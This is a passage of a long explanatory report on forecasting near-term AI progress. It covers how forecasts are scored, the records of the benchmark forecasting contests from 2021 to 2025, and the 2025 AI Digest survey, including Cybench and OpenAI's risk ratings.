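# Forecasting AI progress over the coming months: methods, track records, and the cases of cybersecurity and workplace tasks

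## How near-term AI forecasts are made and scored

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Near-term forecasts cover roughly the next 3 to 24 months. Researchers, professional forecasters, companies and governments all make them. Many concern a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. For example, a forecast might estimate the share of a given set of mathematics problems that the best model will solve by the end of December. Others give a date, such as the month in which a model first carries out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Some concern the risk level a developer will assign to its own model, for example for its usefulness to hackers. Others estimate a share of tasks, such as the fraction of an office worker's assignments that a model can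 complete to an acceptable standard.

Much of the public argument about AI timelines concerns a more distant target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, because it has not arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat this as a basic weakness of the field. (The authors disclose that language models drafted most of the review's prose; the authors directed and checked it.) They cite two surveys of AI researchers that asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. The middle estimate was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, and no one can yet say which was better.

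Forecasts made a few months ahead resolve soon enough for forecasters to be scored and learn from the result, but a single product launch can decide the answer. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading laboratories released major models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each model briefly held top positions on capability benchmarks. A question closing in mid-November could have had quite a different answer from the same question closing in mid-December, with no change in the underlying pace of research. One miss over six months is therefore weak evidence about how well a forecaster understands the trend. Even ten misses may be weaker evidence than they seem if one surprising model caused them all.

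### Four families of method

The oldest approach is to pool human judgement. Many people give estimates, and an organiser takes the middle one or a weighted average, or lets a betting market set a price. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with outstanding records in earlier contests), to predict long-term risks. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

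Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past values of one measure and extends it to predict future ones. For instance, the testing organisation METR tracks the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continues and the best model today has a time horizon of one hour, the best model 14 months from now should have one of four hours. Extrapolation has a good record in related fields such as computer chips, but it assumes that the trend will continue and cannot predict when it will break.

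A statistical model can combine results from many benchmarks into one number per AI system, called a capability index. If a new system has published scores on only six of forty benchmarks, the model uses those six to estimate the system's index score and its results on the other 34. Forecasters can then extend the trend in index scores over time to predict the scores of future systems.

The remaining methods forecast progress from its causes: computing power, money, researchers, better algorithms, and the feedback from AI systems helping to build their successors. A 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson uses the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency to calculate how quickly capability would rise once AI does part of the research. Sarma and colleagues point out that the replacement rate affects the result most and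 that nobody knows it well. They think such a model is useful because its author has to write down the assumptions.

In practice, these families of methods overlap. Forecasting contest participants have usually seen the trend lines, and people who build causal models check their output against them. Sarma and colleagues consider the recent shift of several methods towards earlier AGI dates a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social circles and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This makes the agreement between methods somewhat weaker evidence.

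### Probabilities, intervals and scores

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 100%. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the forecaster spreads the probability over the possible values, and forecasters often summarize that spread with a median and an 80% interval. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to exceed as not. A group's median forecast is the middle one when its members' forecasts are put in order. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, usually with a 10% chance left on each side. With that even split, someone who expects a benchmark score of 60%, with an 80% interval from 45% to 78%, gives a 10% chance to a score above 78%.

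The standard score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year (these are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize). He cites the figure as a case of forecasters underestimating AI. The 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if the question resolves as yes and 0.0025 if it resolves as no.

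The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The first term is zero only when p equals q.

Still, events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so a single score can't show whether a forecaster had bad luck or bad judgement. That takes a long record, which can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in twenty of the events they give a 5% chance will happen, and about four in five of their 80% intervals will contain the outcome. Calibration alone doesn't show much skill, since a person who knows that a third of such questions end in "yes" can answer 33% every time and be perfectly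 calibrated. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

Forecasts of a quantity need a different scoring rule. One common rule takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual value. Another turns the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions (will a model's score exceed 50%? 51%? 52%?), applies the Brier score to each and adds up the results, which gives partial credit for a near miss. Under either rule, a narrow forecast scores best if it is close to the actual value and worst if it is far off.

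### How a question resolves, and how it fails

A forecast is scored against its resolution, the settled outcome of the question. The question writer decides in advance the deadline, the source of the result and the rule for interpreting it. Benchmark questions go wrong in a few typical ways, even though they end in a published number and so look easy to settle.

One is saturation, which occurs when the best scores are so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates models. Sarma and colleagues describe this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models scored in the high 80s. At that point, a forecaster who expected explosive progress and one who expected very slow progress would both have predicted a score close to 90%, so the result could not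 have been used to judge which of them was right.

Sometimes nobody reports the result. Developers choose which benchmarks to run and publish, and by the time a question closes they may have stopped reporting a test that was popular when the question opened. The organiser can then use the last published score, which will tend to understate progress, or cancel the question. Some cancellations are normal in a forecasting contest. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), an analysis for the forecasting platform Metaculus, lists 30 cancelled questions out of 327 in a spring 2026 tournament that covered a wide range of subjects.

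The test conditions can also change between forecast and resolution. A benchmark score depends on the prompt, the number of attempts, the token budget (the cap on how much text the model may read and write) and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps). Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that developers frequently report scores from non-standard prompts and that outside testers often get substantially lower scores. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, that differed substantially from the version released to the public. A question about "Llama 4's rank" would have had two defensible answers. Question writers can prevent this by naming one tester and one set-up, but the forecast then covers less.

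### Forecasts by language models

Language models now also make forecasts, about AI and other subjects. Usually, a program gives the model a question, retrieves recent news and combines several answers. For example, a system from the company Cassi AI breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for each, filters the results by relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then produces the final probability.

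The best-known test of such systems is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks only about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot have leaked into a model's training data, as the research group Epoch AI notes. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing equality,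 and the Institute cautiously calls the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison, answered within days. Its post *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single session in July 2024, while the models keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Good Judgment adds that many questions from prediction platforms, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really data look-ups. It also suspects that models copy market prices, because ForecastBench shows participants the current price and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. An earlier Good Judgment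 post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a survey respondent who expected some system to pass the human score by luck, given enough attempts.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), has since tested the copying charge on 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests. On an index where a constant 50% forecast scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. Most of the apparent skill on these questions therefore comes from the price in the prompt. However, the humans also saw the price, and some wrote that they relied on it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating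 it, so the finding weakens the evidence of skill for both humans and models but leaves the claim of parity between them roughly unchanged.

The frozen human baseline is the more serious problem, and the best evidence on it comes from outside ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls for humans and machines to answer the same questions at the same time under the same rules. Metaculus comes close to that. It compares ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, with the ten best AI systems on shared questions, and hides the humans' answers from the machines. To score each question, it divides the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20.03, meaning it typically gave the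 true outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did. By spring 2026 the gap was −1.25, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts it at −0.26 for the latest season, far too small to distinguish from zero. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in these contests in July, but that lead nearly disappeared in the two newest seasons. The company can still reply that Metaculus professionals are not its superforecasters. Pooling alone does not explain the machines' gains, since a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08.

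Matching human forecasters on elections and interest rates does not show that language models can forecast AI progress. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where the best humans and the best machines have both underestimated progress every year, but adds that some experts see no special problem. If the pattern is real, replacing a human panel with cheaper language models would produce the same underestimates faster.

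### The case for regular tournaments

Sarma and colleagues want frequent forecasting contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of who was right. They base the idea on the geopolitical tournaments that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which showed that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that clearly beat the baseline. In AI, organisers would give machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets the same questions and compare the accuracy of their probabilities, because there is currently no empirical basis for weighting knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting. The results could then be used to weight the same people's forecasts when they disagree about more distant events. Sarma and colleagues also want standard question formats, since a change of wording can move the median answer in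 a survey by decades.

The authors concede that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long, vague ones, and that no one has solved how to turn short-range records into weights for long-range forecasts. They add that if the shortest timelines are right, much of this work would come too late to matter. The first problem affects anyone who wants a date for AGI, but a record on 12-month questions is directly relevant to someone planning next year's cyber defences, provided it covers enough separate model releases that no single launch decides the ranking.

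## Early forecasting contests: benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast AI progress on four benchmarks. Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, recruited 60 to 70 participants. For each benchmark, they gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

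Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, are now often cited in arguments about AI forecasting. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems released by Steinhardt's group, and MMLU is the 57-subject exam described above. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests how well systems recognise actions in video, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests how well they classify images altered to fool them. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The contestants expected this to rise to 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had expected the problems to stay hard for some time.

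*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that by 30 June 2022 the best scores were 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU, where the MMLU forecast was 57.1%. Both scores were in the far upper tails of the forecast distributions, outside the 90% intervals. Scores on the other two benchmarks fell within their intervals, at 75.3% for video recognition (forecast 73.0%) and 66.6% for recognition of altered images (forecast 70.4%). If the intervals were calibrated and the questions independent, two or more misses out of four would happen only about 5% of the time.

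The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on extra technical text, and it came out on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the record on 30 June would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic. The longer forecasts were too low regardless of that timing, since AI systems had almost reached the score that contestants expected for mid-2025 three years early.

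Steinhardt considered whether the contestants lacked skill or effort. The prize money averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions for the contest, replied that the limit might explain the MMLU miss. He gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the outcome inside his 90% interval. On MATH, he thought 50.3% would very probably still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast for 2026, made with software that had no such limit. The score from June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so low pay and clumsy software can't account for the MATH miss.

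### The later rounds

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the next round, and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). MATH scores had risen by roughly 2.9 percentage points a month since March 2021, which would give 85% by June 2023. But scores on a new benchmark often jump at the start and then climb more slowly, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace and got 71%. He then listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its answers, and estimated how many points each would add, which also gave 71%. After seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, he settled on 73%. His median for MMLU was 82%. Hypermind's contestants forecast lower scores, 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU.

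The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt places them at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his own distributions and judges that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's range for MATH contained the result. Its range for MMLU was again far off, even though its forecasts closed four weeks after his. This evidence is limited, because it covers only two questions and Steinhardt competed, judged the MATH question and wrote the review. However, he had published his forecasts and his reasons a year ahead.

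By the start of 2025 the best MATH score was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). In 2021, contestants had forecast 52% for mid-2025, and the Metaculus median in July 2022 was still only 88%. The final Metaculus forecast was 95%, but people could revise it until the question closed, so it is weak evidence of foresight. Comparisons across the later years also depend on which tools models may use. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether that should count, since the human competitors used for comparison had no calculators.

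### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Minerva was released during the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants made initial forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then made final forecasts. In the initial stage, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH at 55%, only a few points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt suggests that domain experts may have done better in that stage simply because they had heard of Minerva's result before making their forecasts.

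The final forecasts were higher but still too low. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its report, the Institute gives the probability that each group had put on the outcome of four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
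| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups in the tournament forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. They each put more than 90% of their probability on dates later than the actual one.

Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate technology questions help explain this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than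 the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Averaging over both subjects hides this difference, so the overall tie is weak evidence that the two groups are equally good at forecasting AI.

Two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, also did well, and individual participants beat neither. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Those conditions favour such rules, but they did not hold for MATH. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

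The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-range scores from this tournament are almost no help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### The Metaculus tournament

Most of the AI questions in these two contests were about benchmarks. A larger set, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, also covered computing power, economic indicators and counts of research papers. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked them for bias by finding how much of the crowd's distribution lay below the actual value on each question. If the forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, these fractions spread evenly between 0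 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the crowd expected too little progress. (Where a lower number meant faster progress, Prieto reversed the scale.)

Prieto found no evidence of bias across the questions as a whole, but only because the crowd's errors roughly cancelled out. It underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that error. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

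Prieto doubts that these questions can support the obvious conclusion that AI does well on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

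The crowd's accuracy was poor by Metaculus standards. Prieto used a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about quantities. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score below zero when the outcome lands in a tail. The comparison with 2.17 is somewhat unfair, since many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Within the tournament, though, Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the gap between closing and resolution grew, or that it improved with more forecasters.

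### Why the misses ran one way

All three contests underestimated benchmark progress. One explanation is that a new benchmark has no trend to extrapolate. In 2021 people had tried only a few systems on MATH, and all had done badly. That justifies a wide distribution but not a narrow one centred a few points above the current score, particularly as forecasters could have used other benchmarks as a guide. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication.

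The next round counts against this explanation more directly. Hypermind's contestants did acceptably on MATH but missed badly on MMLU, even though by mid-2022 MMLU had a series of scores going back two years and MATH had essentially two data points. Steinhardt estimated the MMLU trend at about 1.2 points a month. Extending that trend for a year from 67.5% gives about 82%, much closer to the outcome of 86.4% than Hypermind's median of 72.5%. The median was even lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt calculated for a model combining the strengths of two existing models.

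Changes in method after the forecast explain more of the first MATH miss. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, had trained on far more mathematical text than earlier models, and produced many solutions to each problem before choosing the most common answer. Choosing the most common answer added almost 17 points, while making the model nearly nine times larger added only 7. Without that step, Minerva would have scored about 33%, far above the forecast of 12.7%, so no single technique accounts for the whole error.

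New methods also tend to push the result up, because these questions asked for the best score so far, which can't fall. If ten research groups try new ideas and nine fail, only the success affects the record. A forecaster can allow for this without knowing which idea will work, by giving the forecast a long upper tail. Hypermind's software made that difficult, and Lifland said he would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves. The same asymmetry may help explain why Prieto found underestimates on benchmarks but not on counts of papers, where one group's breakthrough barely changes the total.

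The 2023 round shows the limits of this explanation too. GPT-4 set the MMLU record with an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples, and Steinhardt credits the gain mainly to scale. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on its own correct step-by-step solutions, only to make its output easier to process. Steinhardt guesses that this training added 8 points and that most of the rest of the gain came from a larger and better-trained model. He had anticipated most sources of improvement, though he forgot that larger models usually train on more data. His forecast and the Metaculus crowd's were still close because they assumed that several improvements would arrive, and they didn't need to know which ones.

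The contests also contain fewer independent surprises than their question counts suggest. GPT-4 held the MMLU record in June 2023 and was the basis of the MATH record. The four AI outcomes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament all drew on the same few years of progress in language models. If the probabilities in the table stand for the chance of progress at least as fast as what occurred, and the four questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. If the questions were instead as closely linked as possible, that chance would equal the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The actual degree of dependence is somewhere between these extremes. Even if the questions were as closely linked as possible, the superforecasters' record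 looks like a mistake, though the experts' then looks like moderately bad luck.

Correlation can make one error look like many, but it doesn't determine the direction of the error, and in a different period forecasters might have erred the other way. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. An earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, with 34 resolved questions, showed no bias either way. The clearest underestimates all date from the years when language models began to improve quickly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Steinhardt listed his own past underestimates as a reason to raise his 2022 forecast, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who cited the first MATH result as a reason not to underestimate future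 progress.

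## The 2025 AI Digest survey: five benchmarks, risk levels and revenue

By the end of 2024, forecasters could learn from several years of underestimating benchmark scores, and the next large set of forecasts came from people who already expected fast progress. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. For the end of 2025, its 421 respondents forecast AI's scores on five benchmarks, the four risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, the revenue of three AI companies and the level of public concern about technology.

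Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance of it leading to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

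AI researchers as a whole expected slower progress. In the 2023 survey described earlier, their middle estimate for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, though that question wasn't limited to cognitive work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, and Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. The general public expects even slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in spring 2026 the public's median date for AI reliably completing eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts. So when AI Digest's respondents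 guessed too low, most other groups would probably have guessed even lower.

### The five benchmarks

The table gives the best score that the organisers showed respondents, the median forecast for the end of 2025 and the outcome. Where OpenAI's o3 model changed the best score during the survey, the later score is in brackets.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
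|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing 500 real problems in Python software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer, such as editing a spreadsheet | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

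A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the code supplied with each problem, and a score of 1 matches an engineer's reference solution. Human experts given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the top tenth reached 1.22.

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the recorded outcome at that time was 66.3%. The OSWorld figures are also hard to compare over time, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

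The respondents' uncertainty was about right. They could optionally give 80% intervals, and 557 of the 684 valid intervals (81%) contained the outcome. The share ranged by benchmark from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is much better than the Hypermind contestants' record in 2022, but the 684 intervals are about only five outcomes, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

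The close match on RE-Bench may make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems, apparently without checking what was possible.

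### How o3 moved the starting points

Three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that it scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The organisers updated the figures on the survey form, and later respondents generally forecast higher scores.

On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The earlier group's median for the end of 2025 was therefore near 10%, a score o3 had already passed before the end of 2024. About a third of the people on the survey's leaderboard had answered before the announcement. The combined median of 40% was close to the outcome of 40.7% partly because of this mix of early and late answers. If everyone had answered after the announcement, the median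 would have been around 50%.

The later group may have overestimated partly because the tester changed. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured the outcome, and its highest score for o3 was only 18.7%. The reviewer at Epoch AI also overestimated progress in May 2025, expecting FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by December. In hindsight, the reviewer attributes this to giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump and assuming that models would solve the problems in order of their official difficulty.

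The o3 announcement may also have pushed up the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. Later respondents saw a starting score of 71.7%, o3's result, although some still reasoned from the original 55%. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a progress report by the organisers (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), rejected o3's score because it came from the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. The best score it accepted from December 2024 was 62%, nearly 10 points lower.

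Respondents also expected a high score because coding suits reasoning models, laboratories work hard to improve on this benchmark, and benchmark scores often climb quickly once they reach the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. Flawed problems probably don't explain it, since they make up only 5% to 10% of the set, and the models Epoch has tested have between them solved 87% of the problems. A 7-point overestimate on one benchmark could also be chance.

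### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. These are security exercises in which the solver finds a hidden string by exploiting a planted weakness. The first human team to solve each task took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. The survey used scores from "unguided" runs, in which the model has to complete the task without being led through the intermediate steps. The outcome of 82% comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic set up.

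Part of the miss came from the survey form, which listed the best existing score as 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and colleagues say they didn't know about that result while the survey was running. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points over the year, to 62%, and the same gain from 45% gives 72%. Using odds instead, which allows for slower gains near 100%, gives almost the same answer. Going from 35% to 62% triples the odds of solving a task, and tripling the odds at 45% gives 71%. If respondents did reason from the number on the form, the outdated score explains about half of the 20-point error.

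For the rest, the reviewer at Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' written reasons and suggests two explanations. Some respondents didn't extrapolate the trend at all. They said the tasks were hard, without explaining how they got from that to a number. But a benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how fast scores will rise. FrontierMath was much harder for the models of late 2024, yet its best score rose from 2% to 40.7%. The S-curve argument that led some respondents to forecast too high on SWE-bench Verified would have helped them here, since a score of 35% or 45% is already near the steep middle of the curve.

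Other respondents expected laboratories to withhold high scores, reasoning that a strong result on a hacking test would suggest a dangerous model and attract scrutiny. Since the question depended on reported scores, respondents had to forecast both what models could do and what companies would disclose. Someone who was sure that the best model would solve 80% of the tasks, but saw a 60% chance that nobody would report a score much above 35%, should have given a median near 35%. They would have been right about hacking ability and wrong about the companies, but their answer would have looked the same as that of someone who expected little progress. Organisers could tell the two apart by asking first for the probability that a laboratory publishes a new score, and then for the likely score if one does.

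These explanations are the reviewer's guess, based on a small share of the 345 people who answered the question. Still, signs of faster progress appeared soon after the survey closed. By May 2025, OpenAI had reported scores of 23% for o1, 58% for o3 and 70% for its Deep Research system on its own set of professional capture-the-flag tasks.

AI Futures Project staff did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Three of them, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 overall. But Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. Their success on Cybench may therefore reflect high expectations for AI progress in general more than any special insight into hacking.

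### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would go up by one level by the end of 2025. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.)

| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
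|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Cancelled | None |

The mean of the three scores is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. Even if 60%, 30% and 65% had been exactly the right probabilities, the expected score would have been about 0.226, only a little better than the actual score. With those probabilities, all three events would have happened about 12% of the time if they were independent, and up to 30% of the time if they were closely linked. They probably were linked to some degree, because one company made all three ratings and a single strong model could raise several of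 them.

The score also depends heavily on how the organisers resolved the CBRN question. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a new one that dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical risks differently. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that the question would resolve as ambiguous, but it counted as a yes in the final results. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard. If the organisers had cancelled the question, the mean score for the same forecasts would have been 0.141, which would have looked good.

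A model could reach the high CBRN risk level either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a CBRN threat. Many respondents argued that the first was hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they were wrong to doubt that models would give non-experts meaningful help. Weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI reported with Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

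The other two ratings rose to medium early in the year, before OpenAI changed its framework in April. Deep Research reached that level for cybersecurity and o3-mini for autonomy. Respondents were forecasting for the whole of 2025, so the early dates are weak evidence that their forecasts of 60% and 65% were too low.

### Revenue and public concern

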